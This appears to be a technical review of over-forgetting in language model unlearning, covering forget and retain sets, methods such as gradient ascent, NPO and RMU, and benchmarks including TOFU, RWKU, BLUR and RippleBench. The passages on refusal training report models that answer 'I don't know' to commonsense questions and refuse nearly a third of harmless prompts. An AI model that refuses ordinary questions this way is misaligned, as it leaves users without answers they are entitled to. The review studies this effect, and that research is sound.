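# Over-Forgetting in Language Model Unlearning: Damage to Neighboring Entities and Related Facts

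## What unlearning is meant to remove, and what counts as removing too much

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer outputs chosen knowledge but can still do everything else it could before. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from a very large body of text, and in doing so stores many facts in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. These facts are not stored in separate entries that an engineer could look up and delete.

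People want knowledge removed from language models for different reasons. European privacy law gives people a right to be forgotten, publishers object when a model reproduces their books, and developers worry about knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. The direct remedy is to delete the relevant text from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), who review more than 180 papers in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, judge this too expensive to be practical for large models. The usual approach is to adjust the finished model's parameters with a comparatively short round of further training. This often also removes knowledge that nobody asked to remove, which is called over-forgetting.

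### The target and the data that stand in for it

The target is the person, event, topic or set of facts that the model should forget. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget the Challenger disaster, the loss of a US space shuttle and its crew in January 1986. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses this example in SUITE, its test of unlearning. After unlearning, the model should not be able to say how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart (73), but it should still be able to say what year Challenger first flew (1983). Both questions name the same shuttle, and much of what the model learned about one fact probably came from documents that also mention the other.

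Developers train on a forget set, a collection of texts or questions about the target, which never matches the target perfectly. *Confess What You Know* (2026) found that a forget set that was too narrow left memorized material in place, while one padded with material the model had never learned added little forgetting and did a good deal of damage. The paper traces the damage to gradients, the directions in which training moves the parameters. The gradient from the never-learned items overlapped far more with the gradient of the knowledge to be kept than the gradient from the memorized items did. So some over-forgetting starts with the choice of data, before the choice of method.

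The retain set contains examples of knowledge the model should keep, and training uses them to preserve the model's existing behavior. Strictly defined, it is all the training data outside the forget set, but developers often cannot obtain or store all of that data. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) instead uses a mixture of general text and neighboring data (material that resembles the forget set but is not meant to be forgotten).

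Some retain sets leave out the neighbors. For *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which covers hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, researchers collected subject-specific retain sets but used general Wikipedia articles instead. Their method worked better when the retain set was quite unlike the forget set, because similar text risked teaching the removed knowledge back to the model. In the Challenger case, using general Wikipedia articles would leave little or nothing in the training data to protect the model's knowledge of the shuttle's earlier flights.

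### The usual objective and five methods

Most methods minimize a sum of two losses:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta; D_F) + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_R)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $D_F$ for the forget set and $D_R$ for the retain set. The forget loss falls as the model forgets the target, and the retain loss falls as it retains everything else. The developer chooses the weight $\lambda$.

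The retain loss has two common forms. One is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, which rewards the model for giving the answers written there. The other, which *CALIBURN* (2026) describes, penalizes the model when its predictions differ from those it made before unlearning, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two probability distributions. The KL penalty would therefore preserve a mistake the original model made, which the ordinary loss would correct.

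Raising $\lambda$, the weight on the retain loss, can improve both forgetting and retention. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, varied the weight from 0 to 5 on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model is first trained on facts about 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. Performance on other knowledge rose throughout. Forgetting also improved as the weight went from 0 to 2, and got worse only beyond that. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves the general form of an answer, which leaves the forget loss to remove the particular facts.

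Five methods recur in the experiments on over-forgetting.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the model's prediction error on the forget set. It minimizes $\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)]$, where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to answer $y$ after question $x$. This loss has no lower bound, so the updates continue at full strength even on answers that the model has already forgotten.

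Gradient difference, or GradDiff, combines gradient ascent with the ordinary training loss on the retain set. If the retain set covered the shuttle's earlier flights, GradDiff would lower the probability of "73 seconds" while continuing to train the model on "1983".

Negative preference optimization (NPO) works with the ratio $r$ of each forget-set answer's current probability to its probability under the original model, and minimizes

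$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+r^{\beta})\big]$$

for some positive $\beta$. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight that shrinks toward zero as the answer becomes improbable, so the push fades once the work is done. In a simple logistic model, Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that the parameters drift from their starting point only logarithmically with the number of steps, against linearly under gradient ascent.

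Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's representations, the internal activation vectors that encode an input. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes RMU as training that steers the activations for forget-set texts at one chosen layer toward a random direction, while keeping the activations for retain-set texts close to those of a frozen copy of the original model. An early version in *The WMDP Benchmark* instead steered activations along the difference between those for "novice" and "expert" prompts.

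Refusal training teaches the model to respond to each question in the forget set with a reply such as "I don't know". This determines what a user will see, whereas Peleg and colleagues found that methods that only suppress the answer can leave gibberish or harmful made-up answers in its place. However, refusals can spread beyond the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues observed models answering "I don't know" to commonsense questions.

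### Over-forgetting, under-forgetting and collapse

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, write that a model should lose its knowledge within the scope of unlearning while its answers outside that scope stay consistent. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) says the model should give in-scope text a probability close to zero, and out-of-scope text about as much probability as before, or more.

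Suppose a developer wants a model to forget the Challenger disaster. After unlearning, the model should no longer be able to answer how long after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. If it also can't answer when Challenger first flew, that is over-forgetting. Under-forgetting is the survival of target knowledge under phrasings that training did not use. For example, the model might fail the direct question but answer "73" when someone asks how many seconds into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred. One model can show both failures at once, so losing facts about the shuttle's earlier flights is not evidence that it has forgotten the disaster.

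These labels presuppose a boundary that can be hard to draw. Liu and colleagues point out that drawing it means deciding when one fact logically implies another. For example, the fact that Challenger's tenth flight was its last belongs to the shuttle's service record, which the developer wants to keep, but it also hints at the shuttle's loss. Until the developer decides whether the model should forget this fact, nobody can say whether a wrong answer about it is success or damage.

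General collapse is a different failure, in which the model produces nonsense on any prompt. Zhang, Lin and colleagues saw it when they ran gradient ascent alone on TOFU. Performance on other knowledge quickly fell to zero and the output turned to gibberish. The score for forgetting rose briefly and then fell too, peaking at the sixth gradient step when the task was to forget 1% of the authors. Gibberish scores badly because the score measures resemblance to a model that never saw the forgotten authors, and such a model would still write fluent, if wrong, answers about them.

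Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) suggest a possible mechanism in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*. They removed one token at a time from a prompt and measured how much the log probability of the model's answer changed, which shows how heavily the answer depends on each token. In a collapsed model, the answer no longer depended on any of them. They attribute this to a forget loss that penalizes every token in the forget set alike, so training weakens the model's use of common words like "when" and "did" as well as the names that identify the target. This is still a hypothesis, because they illustrate it with individual prompts and don't run an experiment that spares the common words.

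A question far from the target distinguishes over-forgetting from collapse. A model that has over-forgotten can still answer in what year Julius Caesar died but fails on Challenger's first flight, while a collapsed model fails on both. A test that covers only neighbors therefore cannot distinguish the two conditions, and a test that reports only an overall average may miss over-forgetting entirely. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) gives an example from image classification, in which each method removed one of ten classes. Several methods kept high accuracy across the retained classes but lost accuracy noticeably on the retained images most similar to the removed class.

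### Two yardsticks for damage

To call something a loss, one needs a model to compare with, and researchers use two.

One baseline is the original model, before unlearning. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026), for instance, measures how far the unlearned model's answers on retained questions have moved from the original's, using ROUGE-L, a score of word overlap. This comparison is easy to make because the original model is always available. It also matches what a user would notice, such as the model no longer being able to give the date of Challenger's first flight when it could before.

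The other standard is a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. It follows from the idea that unlearning should leave the model as if it had never seen the data. Dolgova and Stich (2026) base their theory of localized damage on this standard in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, and they count only degradation on examples that retraining would have preserved.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a benchmark of invented authors, draws on both ideas. Because the authors are fictitious, the model learns about them only in a short round of fine-tuning, and it is practical to repeat that round without the forget set. *TOFU* scores forgetting by computing a "truth ratio" for each question, which is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased right one. A statistical test then compares the distribution of these ratios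 in the unlearned model with the distribution in a model fine-tuned without the forget set. *TOFU* scores what remains by checking for correct answers about the other invented authors, real authors and world facts. If unlearning makes the model get a neighbor wrong, this second score falls, even if retraining would have had the same effect.

The yardsticks part company when retraining would itself change a neighbor. Articles about the Challenger disaster often recount the shuttle's history. If the forget set consists of such articles, a model retrained without them has read less about the earlier flights and may answer questions about them less well, though no unlearning method has touched it. Write $a_o$, $a_r$ and $a_u$ for the accuracy of the original, retrained and unlearned models on questions about those flights. Then

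$$a_o - a_u = (a_o - a_r) + (a_r - a_u)$$

The left side is the damage measured against the original model. On the right, $a_o - a_r$ is the loss that comes from the missing data, and $a_r - a_u$ is the further loss the unlearning method causes. If the original model scored 90%, the retrained one 80% and the unlearned one 70%, the loss would be 20 points against the original model and 10 against the retrained one. If the unlearned model scored 85% instead, it would still show damage against the original model, but it would have kept more accuracy than it needed to match the retrained one.

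Retraining can also improve performance on a neighbor. In the image experiment from *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, the retrained classifier scored higher than the original on retained images close to the removed class (81% against 58% in one comparison). Presumably the original had been misclassifying some of those images as the removed class. An unlearned classifier that scored 70% on them would do better than the original but still fall 11 points short of the retrained model.

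The right standard for unlearning depends on why the knowledge is being removed. If the aim is to honor a data deletion request, the natural standard is a model retrained without that data. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues for comparing internal representations as well as outputs, because traces of the forget set can survive in a model even when its answers no longer reveal them. If the aim is to withhold one topic from users while keeping the product working, the relevant comparison is with what the model could do before unlearning.

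Researchers often cannot compare an unlearned large language model with a retrained one, because retraining costs too much and, for a target such as the Challenger disaster, it is unclear which documents to leave out. Liu and colleagues note that earlier work on forgetting Harry Potter aimed to remove the content wherever the model had learned it, whether from the books, blog posts or news articles. Deleting every document that mentions the Challenger disaster would also remove much of the writing about the shuttle. Studies of damage to related facts have mostly compared the unlearned model with the original, so some of the loss they record might also have occurred with retraining.

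## How neighbor test sets are built and what they miss

Testers measure over-forgetting with a neighbor set, a collection of questions that are close to the unlearning target but outside it. The model answers these questions before and after unlearning. The measured damage depends on the model and the unlearning method, but also on the choice of questions and the scoring method.

### From a target to a list of questions

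The tester first decides who or what counts as near. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, follow links. They start from the Wikipedia page of a famous person the model should forget, treat the pages it links to as candidates, and narrow these down by popularity and with the help of the language model GPT-4. (Opt-Out, one of the protective methods assessed later, also picks neighbors by Wikipedia links.) Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *PRMU*, compare attributes instead. Their benchmark is for multimodal models, which take images as well as text, and it gives each candidate the score

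$$s = o + c - \Delta_y - \Delta_p + v$$

Here $o$ is 1 if the candidate shares the target's occupation and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is defined the same way for nationality. $\Delta_y$ and $\Delta_p$ are the differences in birth year and popularity, and $v$ is the similarity of the two people's pictures, all scaled between 0 and 1. The five candidates with the highest scores become the neighbors.

These rules pick different neighbors. If the target is a shuttle astronaut, the attribute score picks other astronauts of about the same age and fame, whether or not they ever met the target. Links can also lead to a spouse, a home town or the commission that investigated an accident. Neither rule finds questions that share only the target's wording, so testing those requires a separate syntactic neighbor set. Neither rule sorts neighbors by their distance from the target, as distance-graded tests do.

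Jin and colleagues then gave GPT-4 passages from Wikipedia and had it write question–answer pairs, some as direct questions and some as sentences with a blank to fill. In their example, a model made to forget the novelist Stephen King should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

The tester then discards questions that the original model cannot answer, since unlearning can't remove knowledge the model never had. Jin and colleagues kept only questions that Meta's open model LLaMA3 8B answered correctly. Chen and colleagues filtered once with a 32-billion-parameter model and gave every model under test the same questions. This makes results comparable, but the models they tested have 7 or 8 billion parameters and may not know all the answers.

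Questions that a model couldn't answer before unlearning make the damage look smaller. If the model could answer a share $k$ of the questions and unlearning destroys a share $\ell$ of that knowledge, its score falls by about $k\ell$. For example, Jin and colleagues also tested Phi-3 Mini, a smaller model that they had not used to filter the questions. Before unlearning, LLaMA3 scored 90.7 out of 100 on the neighbor questions and Phi-3 scored 58.3. NPO then lowered LLaMA3's score by 18.1 points and Phi-3's by only 7.0. The losses were much closer as shares of the starting scores, at 20% and 12%.

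### Scoring the answers

Both benchmarks score free-form answers by ROUGE-L recall. This is the length of the longest sequence of words, in order but with gaps allowed, that the model's answer shares with the reference answer, divided by the length of the reference. If the reference is "Challenger first flew in April 1983", the wrong answer "Challenger first flew in April 1985" scores 5/6, while the correct answer "1983" scores 1/6. Short reference answers avoid most of this problem.

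A low score also doesn't show whether the model refused, changed the subject or made something up. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez, 2026) compared several reward rules for making models forget ten people from RWKU through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. Neighbor scores barely distinguished two of these rules, though a user would notice the difference in the models' answers at once. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the median neighbor score fell by 0.100 (on a scale of 0 to 1) under a reward for useful answers about the broader topic and by 0.129 under a reward for refusing, and the ranges across the ten people overlapped heavily. But when another language model judged answers to fresh questions on topics around the target, it found a useful broad answer in a median of 98% of cases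 for the model rewarded for giving them and 7% for the model rewarded for refusing.

### TOFU: invented authors, real authors and world facts

TOFU, from early 2024, tests knowledge at several distances from the target. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors, 4,000 in all, and the model has to forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors. Besides the forgotten authors, the test questions cover the other invented authors, real authors and world facts, in order of increasing distance. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) runs the benchmark with 400, 100 and 117 questions in these last three groups.

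Maini and colleagues found that scores fell more on test sets closer to the forget set. As the model forgot, its ROUGE score dropped sharply on the invented authors it was meant to retain, dropped less on real authors, and hardly moved on world facts. They show this ordering in one case, using GradDiff to make Llama-2-7B forget 10 authors. In other runs the curves overlapped, but where they did, the model had collapsed and was writing gibberish, with extremely low scores.

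The retained authors fared worst even though GradDiff trained on them, partly because it trained on only a minority of their questions. It drew one retained question for each of the 200 questions to be forgotten and made five passes through those 200, for at most 1,000 draws. GradDiff therefore never trained on at least 2,800 of the 3,800 retained questions.

Closeness of topic may not have caused the ordering. The model learned about all the invented authors in the same short round of fine-tuning, from answers in the same style, whereas it knew the real authors from its original training. Facts learned together, late in training, might be easily lost together whatever their topic. TOFU's nearest neighbors share the target's profession but have no designed connection to the target, such as a shared book or a marriage, so the benchmark cannot test what happens to a fact that involves both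 the target and someone else.

TOFU's summary score, model utility, obscures some differences between its groups. Maini and colleagues measure the probability of the right answer, ROUGE, and the truth ratio for each of the three retained groups, then take the harmonic mean of the nine numbers. A single score near zero lowers this mean sharply. If eight of the numbers are 0.9 and one is 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.48, while the ordinary average is 0.81. Moderate damage in one group has much less effect. If all three measures for the retained authors fall from 0.9 to 0.7 and the other six stay at 0.9, model utility falls only to 0.82, and a slight decline across all nine could produce the same figure.

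### RWKU: famous people and what surrounds them

RWKU, also from 2024, replaces the invented authors with 200 famous people whom models learned about in their original training. It has 13,131 questions about the targets and 11,379 about their neighbors. Jin and colleagues give the unlearning method only the target's name and the original model, with no forget set or retain set. In most of their experiments, they used the original model to generate texts about the target, then used those texts to train it to forget.

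Each experiment unlearned one person, and the results are averaged over 100 people. The table gives some of the results for LLaMA3 8B. Lower scores are better for the target, and higher scores are better everywhere else. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on school and university subjects, and TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions.

| Method | Target | Neighbors | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
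| Original model | 79.6 | 90.7 | 65.7 | 53.5 |
| Instruction to act as if ignorant | 12.8 | 55.7 | 63.6 | 48.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 | 64.9 | 52.5 |
| Training to prefer made-up facts | 41.9 | 55.2 | 64.1 | 25.8 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 64.8 | 41.2 |
| NPO with LoRA | 69.7 | 86.7 | 64.9 | 54.0 |
| Refusal training | 33.1 | 67.4 | 65.4 | 59.3 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that it is hard to balance efficacy (how thoroughly the model forgets the target) with locality (how well it preserves neighboring knowledge). When NPO was run with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the full model, it did little harm to the neighbors but left most of the target knowledge in place. Methods should therefore be compared at the same level of forgetting. Gradient ascent and training on made-up facts both lowered the target score to 41.9, but the neighbor score was 24 points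 higher with gradient ascent. So some neighbor damage is avoidable, at least at this level of forgetting.

The texts used for forgetting also affect how much neighbors are damaged. When Jin and colleagues ran gradient ascent on the targets' Wikipedia pages instead of the model's own writing, the target score was almost the same (41.4), but the neighbor score was 68.1 rather than 79.0. They suggest that the Wikipedia pages contain much irrelevant knowledge. This agrees with what *Confess What You Know* found about padded forget sets.

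Two rows of the table show that a lower neighbor score does not necessarily mean lost knowledge. Instructing the model to act as if ignorant changes no parameters, yet it lowered the neighbor score by 35 points. Refusal training lowered the score on direct questions about neighbors from 85.3 to 45.6, but lowered the score on fill-in-the-blank sentences only from 95.6 to 86.9. The model evidently still had many of the facts and had learned to decline questions that looked like the ones in its training.

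### How researchers use the two tests now

*K-Bench* (2026) counts TOFU among the three benchmarks that dominate the evaluation of unlearning, along with WMDP and MUSE, which uses news articles and books. *SoK* (2025), a survey, lists newer benchmarks built on TOFU, such as R-TOFU for models that reason step by step. TOFU uses the same questions the model saw in training, which may inflate the scores. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a toolkit that runs many methods on the same tests, paraphrases the questions to address this.

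Researchers often use only the summary score. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) chooses each method's settings by the harmonic mean of model utility and forget quality (the result of TOFU's statistical test). Model utility is itself an average, and damage to the retained authors affects only part of it, so the chosen setting can damage them more than a rejected one would.

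*PreUnlearn* (2026) classes RWKU as a test of direct unlearning, where the pretrained model already has the knowledge, and considers this closer to real deployment than TOFU, which teaches a model facts and then removes them. Few studies run all of RWKU, though. *Confess What You Know* and *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) both report averages over its first ten people. The list is ordered by Wikipedia page views, so these ten are probably among the most famous of its 200 famous people. Ten is also a small sample when results can vary a lot from person to person.

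The neighbor questions also change from study to study. *RepSelect* (2026) unlearns the first ten people on the list together, and its 275 neighbor questions are about the next ten. These are fellow celebrities with no particular link to the targets, and the training protects them directly because the retain set consists of texts about them. A results table for RWKU in *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) reports how well each method forgets and how fluent the text remains, but has no column for neighbors. Two papers that report results on RWKU may therefore have measured quite different kinds of damage, or one of them may have measured none.

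### Why a general exam can stay high

In Jin and colleagues' results, NPO lowered the model's score by 18.1 points on the neighbors and 0.9 points on MMLU. Dilution accounts for some of the gap. If a fraction $f$ of an exam's questions lie near the target and accuracy on them falls by $d$ points, while accuracy on the rest stays the same, the overall score falls by $fd$ points. Even if 2% of the questions in MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, were about topics closely related to a given person, a loss of 18 points on those would lower the total by 0.36 points, which a reader would take for noise.

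Question format also matters. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model may recognize an answer it could no longer produce unaided, and it gets a quarter of its guesses right by chance. Open-ended questions about people and events should be more sensitive, but TriviaQA, which uses them, isn't a dependable substitute for neighbor questions. Its score fell by 12.3 points under NPO. Under gradient ascent it fell by only 1.0 point while the neighbor score fell by 11.7, and under refusal training it rose by 5.8 points while the neighbor score fell by 23.3.

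Some test sets are not independent of the training data. *GONE* (2026) builds its retain set for RWKU from the benchmark's own tests of general ability, reasoning, truthfulness, factuality and fluency. Training on such a retain set can maintain scores on those tests without helping to preserve what the model knows about the neighbors.

### Searching for knowledge holes

A neighbor set written in advance can only find damage where its author thought to look. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, search for the damage with the unlearned model in the loop. They define a knowledge hole as a prompt that meets four conditions:

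1. It is a valid, well-formed question.
2. The original model answers it well.
3. The unlearned model answers it badly.
4. The forget set does not contain the information needed to answer it.

The last condition separates damage from success. A question about the forgotten material itself is not a hole, however badly the model answers.

Ko and colleagues first test what they call adjacent knowledge. They extract keywords from each text in the forget set and have a language model write harmless questions based on them. If the forget set contains instructions for mixing two chemicals into a bomb, an adjacent question might ask about mixing ingredients in cooking, or about a peaceful use of one of the chemicals. Another model, GPT-4o mini, then removes invalid questions and any that the forget set could help answer. For a forget set of biology papers, this filter reduced 1,000 questions to 105,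 probably because the papers contain so much harmless science.

For the wider search they train a second language model to write questions that the unlearned model will answer badly. The main reward for a question $q$ with answer $a$ is

$$J(q,a) = V(q)\,\big[\,10\,G(a) + (1-G(a))\,c(q,a)\,\big]$$

where $V(q)$ is 1 for a valid question and 0 otherwise, $G(a)$ is 1 if the answer is gibberish and 0 otherwise, and $c(q,a)$ runs from 0 to 9 and rises as the answer gets worse. Further terms reward variety, so that the question writer doesn't keep repeating one success. Ko and colleagues keep the questions that earned a full 10, filter them as before, and thin out near-duplicates. They call what these questions reveal latent knowledge holes.

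The study tested four unlearning methods on 7-billion-parameter models. Three were used to make the models forget 50 harmful question–answer pairs on subjects such as weapons and drugs, and the fourth, RMU, was used to make them forget hazardous biology. A language model graded every answer from 1 to 10, and answers graded 1, typically incomplete or gibberish, counted as failures. Before unlearning, the models failed on none of the adjacent questions and on at most 1% of the latent ones.

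| Method | Failures, adjacent | Failures, latent | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5, 51.6 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss and mismatched answers | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5, 51.2 |
| NPO with retain loss | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5, 53.6 |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5, 57.4 |

The 98.7% rate applies to 75 questions that were kept by a search for gibberish answers, so a rate near 100% is expected and does not indicate how often the model fails in ordinary use. The search does show that such failures occur on questions the original model could handle. The adjacent rates are better evidence of prevalence because Ko and colleagues wrote those questions without reference to any unlearned model's answers. Even there, a keyword like "mix" links a question to the forget set more by vocabulary than by subject.

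Gradient ascent with mismatched answers lowered the score on MT-Bench, an open-ended conversation test graded out of 10, from 6.7 to 5.1, whereas MMLU showed only slight damage. All three methods that forgot the harmful pairs improved on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Ko and colleagues attribute this to using TruthfulQA as the retain set.

Ko and colleagues tried two fixes for these failures, and neither fully worked. When they fine-tuned one unlearned model on the questions it had failed, failures on the adjacent questions disappeared, but harmful answers returned in 10% of cases with ordinary training and in 90% with a KL penalty. They also tried adding the failed questions to the retain set, unlearning the original model again and repeating the search. Over three rounds, the new searches still found questions with failure rates of 87%, 95% and 92%. Once developers train on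 any fixed neighbor set or tune against it, a good score shows only that the model does well on those particular questions.

### Holes in multimodal models

*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for knowledge holes in models that answer questions about images. Its neighbors share the form of the forgotten answers instead of the topic. GPT-4o takes a pattern from a harmful answer, such as a numbered list of steps or a phrase like "pack tightly into", and builds a harmless request around it, such as one about baking a cake or opening a jar. The researchers checked the resulting 800 prompts by hand. The forget set has 6,128 harmful examples.

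LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers to these prompts originally averaged 7.17 out of 10 for quality. After RMU the average fell to 1.47, while the model's score on MM-Vet, a general test of multimodal ability, rose slightly from 23.8 to 25.3. RMU also reduced harmful answers from 65% of attempts to none. After refusal training the quality score was 3.96, and the model refused nearly a third of the harmless prompts. Both methods did similar damage to a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

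You et al. describe the holes as systematic across methods, but their results are more mixed. NPO reduced both models' scores to zero on every general test, which shows general collapse and can't be used as evidence of holes. KL minimization (gradient ascent with a KL penalty) hardly reduced harmful answers on LLaVA, though quality still fell to 2.85. On Qwen it neither removed the harmful answers nor caused holes. Their own protective method kept quality at 7.07 on LLaVA with no harmful answers, but on Qwen harmful answers rose from 17% to 80%. The evidence for holes is strong for RMU and refusal training and weak for the other methods. Many of the prompts dictate an answer format, so part of the loss may be in the ability to follow that format, and the facts may be intact.

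### Two questions in one prompt

The questions in all of these tests are about the neighbor alone, but a real user may mention the target in the same prompt. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built BLUR, a benchmark that combines a question the model should no longer answer with one it should. For a model that has to forget Harry Potter, one prompt contains a question about what Harry sees in the Mirror of Erised, followed by one about the name of Iorek Byrnison's kingdom, which comes from a different series of novels.

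Hu and colleagues use the original model's answer to the retained question, asked alone, as the reference. They use ROUGE-L recall to measure how much of that answer the unlearned model reproduces. The table compares results for the retained question asked alone with results for the same kind of question asked in a pair.

| Forget task | Gradient ascent: alone, paired | NPO: alone, paired |
|---|---|---|
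| Harry Potter | 0.31, 0.14 | 0.30, 0.15 |
| Hazardous science (WMDP) | 0.23, 0.06 | 0.19, 0.06 |
| Famous people (RWKU) | 0.25, 0.09 | 0.19, 0.05 |
| Invented authors (TOFU) | 0.32, 0.31 | 0.52, 0.30 |

In most cases the score fell by half or more. The scores for questions asked alone are already low, partly because two correct answers to an open question rarely use the same words. A more serious problem is that Hu and colleagues give no score for the original model on the paired prompts. Even with all its knowledge, that model might also answer the second question more briefly or run out of space after the first. If the original model can answer both questions, some of the drop must come from unlearning. It does attempt both in one published example, but how much of the drop comes from unlearning is unknown.

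BLUR's retained questions also differ from the neighbors in the other tests. For RWKU, Hu and colleagues chose subjects unrelated to any of the 200 people because they thought the benchmark's own neighbors might be too close to the targets to be sure that the model should keep them. So the lost answers concern distant knowledge, and the target's presence in the prompt triggers the loss. Testing one question at a time would miss this effect even if the test set covered every neighbor.

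In a further experiment with a proper control, Hu and colleagues replaced one wrong option in MMLU questions with a term from the forgotten material, such as the name of a viral enzyme in an algebra problem, and left the right answer unchanged. The accuracy of a model that had forgotten hazardous science through RMU dropped from 61% to 50%, while that of models treated with gradient ascent or NPO changed by less than two points. One such term may be enough to trigger RMU's misdirected activations in an unrelated question.

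Some questions cannot be split into a part to forget and a part to keep. Hu and colleagues wrote 50 that compare Harry Potter with *The Lord of the Rings*, such as how the Weasley twins resemble Merry and Pippin, and put them to models that were supposed to have forgotten only Harry Potter. A language model rated the correct information about *The Lord of the Rings* in each answer from 1 to 5, and more than 80% of the answers scored below 3. Here too there is no score for the original model, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what a properly unlearned model should say. SUITE avoids that problem by using separate questions for the target fact, which it phrases in varied ways, and for the facts beside it.

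## How the damage falls off with distance from the target

Measuring how far the harm from unlearning extends takes questions at many distances from the target, because a neighbor set only tests knowledge close to it. TOFU has three groups of retained questions, and scores fell most on the group closest to the forgotten authors. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues, 2025) divides the range of distances into about a thousand steps.

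### The ripple curve

Write $U(\theta, c)$ for the accuracy of a model with parameters $\theta$ on questions about a concept $c$. If unlearning changes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, the loss on that concept is

$$\Delta(c) = U(\theta, c) - U(\theta', c)$$

The ripple curve $R(x)$ is the average of $\Delta(c)$ over all concepts at distance $x$ from the target. If the original model answers 70% of the questions at some distance correctly and the unlearned model answers 60%, $R(x)$ is 10 points at that distance. The curve should be high near the target and low far from it. Rinberg and colleagues don't specify what shape it should have in between, because different uses call for different trade-offs.

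The researchers applied the idea to hazardous biology, using WMDP's 1,273 multiple-choice questions on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, named the topic behind each question, which gave 584 "seed" topics such as anthrax and influenza. An embedding model then turned every English Wikipedia article into a vector, with similar articles getting similar vectors. For each seed topic, the researchers retrieved the 1,000 articles with the closest vectors and used each article's rank as its distance. Claude extracted five to ten facts from each article and used them to write five questions with four options each. The test has 352,961 questions about 70,706 topics.

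For the seed topic Influenza B virus, the first ten ranks include other flu viruses, and ranks 10 to 50 include viral pneumonia. DNA sequencing appears between ranks 250 and 500. Past rank 500, the list has little to do with influenza and includes Berkeley DB, a database program.

The curve is useful only if these ranks match what people mean by "related". Rinberg and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to say which of two topics was closer to a seed topic. On a sample of the easier biology material, workers agreed with the ranking in 62% of answers and disagreed in 15%. In the rest, they called the topics equally close or said they didn't know. Agreement reached 85–97% when one topic was in the top ten and the other was far down the list, but it fell to chance when both were far away. So the curve can show how damage differs between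 broad bands of ranks, but not between individual ranks.

Workers also answered the questions as a check, because worse questions at greater distances would distort the curve. Those who saw the extracted facts answered 76% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 48% for those who did not. Neither figure changed much with distance.

### Eight methods and four models

Rinberg and colleagues tested published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had applied one of eight unlearning methods. These include GradDiff, RMU, and RMU+LAT, a variant of RMU that disturbs the model's activations during training so that the forgetting withstands such disturbances. Three more methods also work on representations. RepNoise makes the activations for harmful text resemble random noise, representation rerouting (RR) turns them in unrelated directions, and PB&J removes the directions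 associated with the target. ELM trains the model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject, and TAR trains it to resist later attempts to reteach the knowledge.

The original model's accuracy is high at every distance. All eight unlearned models lose accuracy close to the seed topics and recover with distance, though some loss remains past rank 50. GradDiff and TAR do the most damage. Their accuracy near the target is more than 25% below the original model's, and substantial losses persist at every distance. ELM recovers smoothly. RMU+LAT, RR and PB&J do less damage near the target, and RR and PB&J come close to the original model's accuracy far from it.

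These differences don't show that RR is more precise than GradDiff. When Rinberg and colleagues compared the methods at distances 1, 50 and 500, those that forgot more near the target also tended to lose more far from it. A method can therefore score well at distance 500 by forgetting little at distance 1. Accuracy also changed during training. Across eight saved stages, RMU's accuracy fell steadily, while ELM's and GradDiff's dropped early and then partly recovered.

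Losses on topics far from the target, such as Berkeley DB, are a sign of general damage. If a model lost 20 points near the target and the loss leveled off at 8 points on unrelated topics, about 12 of the 20 points would be specific to the target's surroundings and the other 8 would be general. GradDiff and TAR cause losses at every distance, so they evidently do a good deal of general damage.

To see whether the base model matters, Rinberg and colleagues repeated the ELM test on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. All four ELM curves, including the original, were nearly identical, which they take as a sign that the curve depends on the method and not the model. The evidence for this is limited. They compared RMU on only Llama and Zephyr, and Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral. More importantly, all four models forgot the same subject and answered the same questions, so the curves would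 also match if their shape depended on what was forgotten and not on the method.

### The gap next to the test questions

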